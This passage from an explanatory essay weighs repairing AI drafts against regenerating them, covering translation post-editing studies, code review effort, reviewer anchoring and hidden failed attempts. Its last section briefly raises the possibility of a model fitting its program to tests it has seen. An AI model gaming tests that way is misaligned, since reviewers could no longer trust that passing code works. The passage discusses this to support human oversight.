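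All but the last of these experiments compare correcting a machine's draft with human translation. Most support correcting the draft, but they don't show that it takes less work than regenerating, because none had the machine produce a fresh draft. Sarti and colleagues also did not assess the quality of the finished translations.

People's impressions are a poor guide to which method is faster. Four of the 18 translators thought post-editing had slowed them down, although the recorded times showed gains for everyone. The developers in Becker and colleagues' trial made the opposite mistake. They believed AI had cut their time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. A team that wants to know whether repairing or regenerating is faster should probably time both.

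### How much of an earlier review still counts

Suppose a reviewer has read a 400-line program, approved 395 lines and asked for changes to the other five. If the AI patches those five, the reviewer can read just the new lines and any code that depends on them, but if it regenerates the program, they have to read the whole thing again. This advantage is an inference, since none of the studies above timed a second review.

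Some of the work from the first review remains useful after regeneration. The reviewer already understands the task, knows which mistakes to look for and can reuse any tests written during the first review. A second full reading should therefore take less time than the first, though no measurement here shows how much less.

A patch can also invalidate the old review of code it doesn't change. In the earlier example of customer ratings, `average` and `best` both call `load`. A one-line change to `load` alters what both functions return, so the reviewer has to check all three.

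Repair no longer saves reviewers work if the model rewrites what it was supposed to correct. Edit precision, the share of changed lines that a repair needed, varies widely between coding models. In translation, *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human post-editors changed 52.2% of the segments they received, while language models overwrote between 87% and 99% of human drafts. After a repair like that, a reviewer who had approved the draft would have to check most of it again.

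### When nobody questions the first design

Repeated patching draws a reviewer's attention to the latest change. By the fifth patch, the reviewer may have checked every correction carefully without asking whether the program should work this way. This risk is also inferred, because the experiments on repeated repair measured the code but not how people reviewed it.

The nearest measurement comes from Green and colleagues, who found that post-edited translations stayed closer to the machine's draft than unaided ones did. Translators could delete the draft and start again, but they usually worked from it. Raters still preferred the post-edited translations, so a first draft can influence a person without making the work worse. A poor software design may do more lasting harm than an awkward sentence, because later code depends on the design.

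METR's maintainers reviewed several attempts at the same issue, one at a time, and their acceptance rate didn't change detectably as they went on. The estimated change was a rise of 1.6 percentage points per round, with a plausible range from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of 9. This is only partial evidence of how repeated exposure affects reviewers. Each attempt was a separate patch, mostly from different models, so the result doesn't directly show what happens when a reviewer sees the same draft patched again and again.

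A reviewer can ask for one fresh draft, written without the old code, before approving a much-patched program. In the example above, the draft would take another 20 minutes to read, but it would give the reviewer a second design for comparison. That is probably worthwhile for code that others will build on and excessive for a script that someone will run once.

### What discarded attempts hide

An output that passes on the fiftieth attempt deserves less trust than one that passes on the first, even though the two can look identical to the reviewer. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with 50% of drafts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. The tests accept every correct draft and 5% of faulty ones. An output accepted on the first attempt is correct 87% of the time. One first accepted on the fiftieth is correct only 17% of the time, because an easy task would almost certainly have produced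 an accepted draft much earlier.

The inputs are invented, but Stroebl and colleagues' model of easy and hard tasks has the same effect. If the system deletes the failed drafts, the reviewer loses the evidence that the task is hard and may read the fiftieth draft no more carefully than the first.

Repair loops can hide failures in the same way. *Between the Commits* (2026) compared the commits, or saved versions, of a codebase written entirely by Claude with transcripts of the working sessions. In 15 cases, about 14% of the times Claude generated code, a check failed and Claude corrected something before committing. None of these failures would appear in the commit history, which earlier studies of AI code quality had relied on. Human programmers also fix many mistakes before committing, so there is no human figure to compare with the 14%.

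That measurement also shows why a log needs more than a count. Eight of the 15 cases were errors in the tests, and three were tests that Claude had failed to update after a correct change. Only four were errors in the code. A reviewer who saw only "15 failures" would think the code was much less reliable than it was.

A useful log would record how many attempts the system made, why each one failed, and whether the model saw the failing tests before it tried again. The last item matters because a model that has seen the tests may have fitted its program to them. Software can record this automatically, and the reviewer needs only a line or two of it to decide how closely to read the program.
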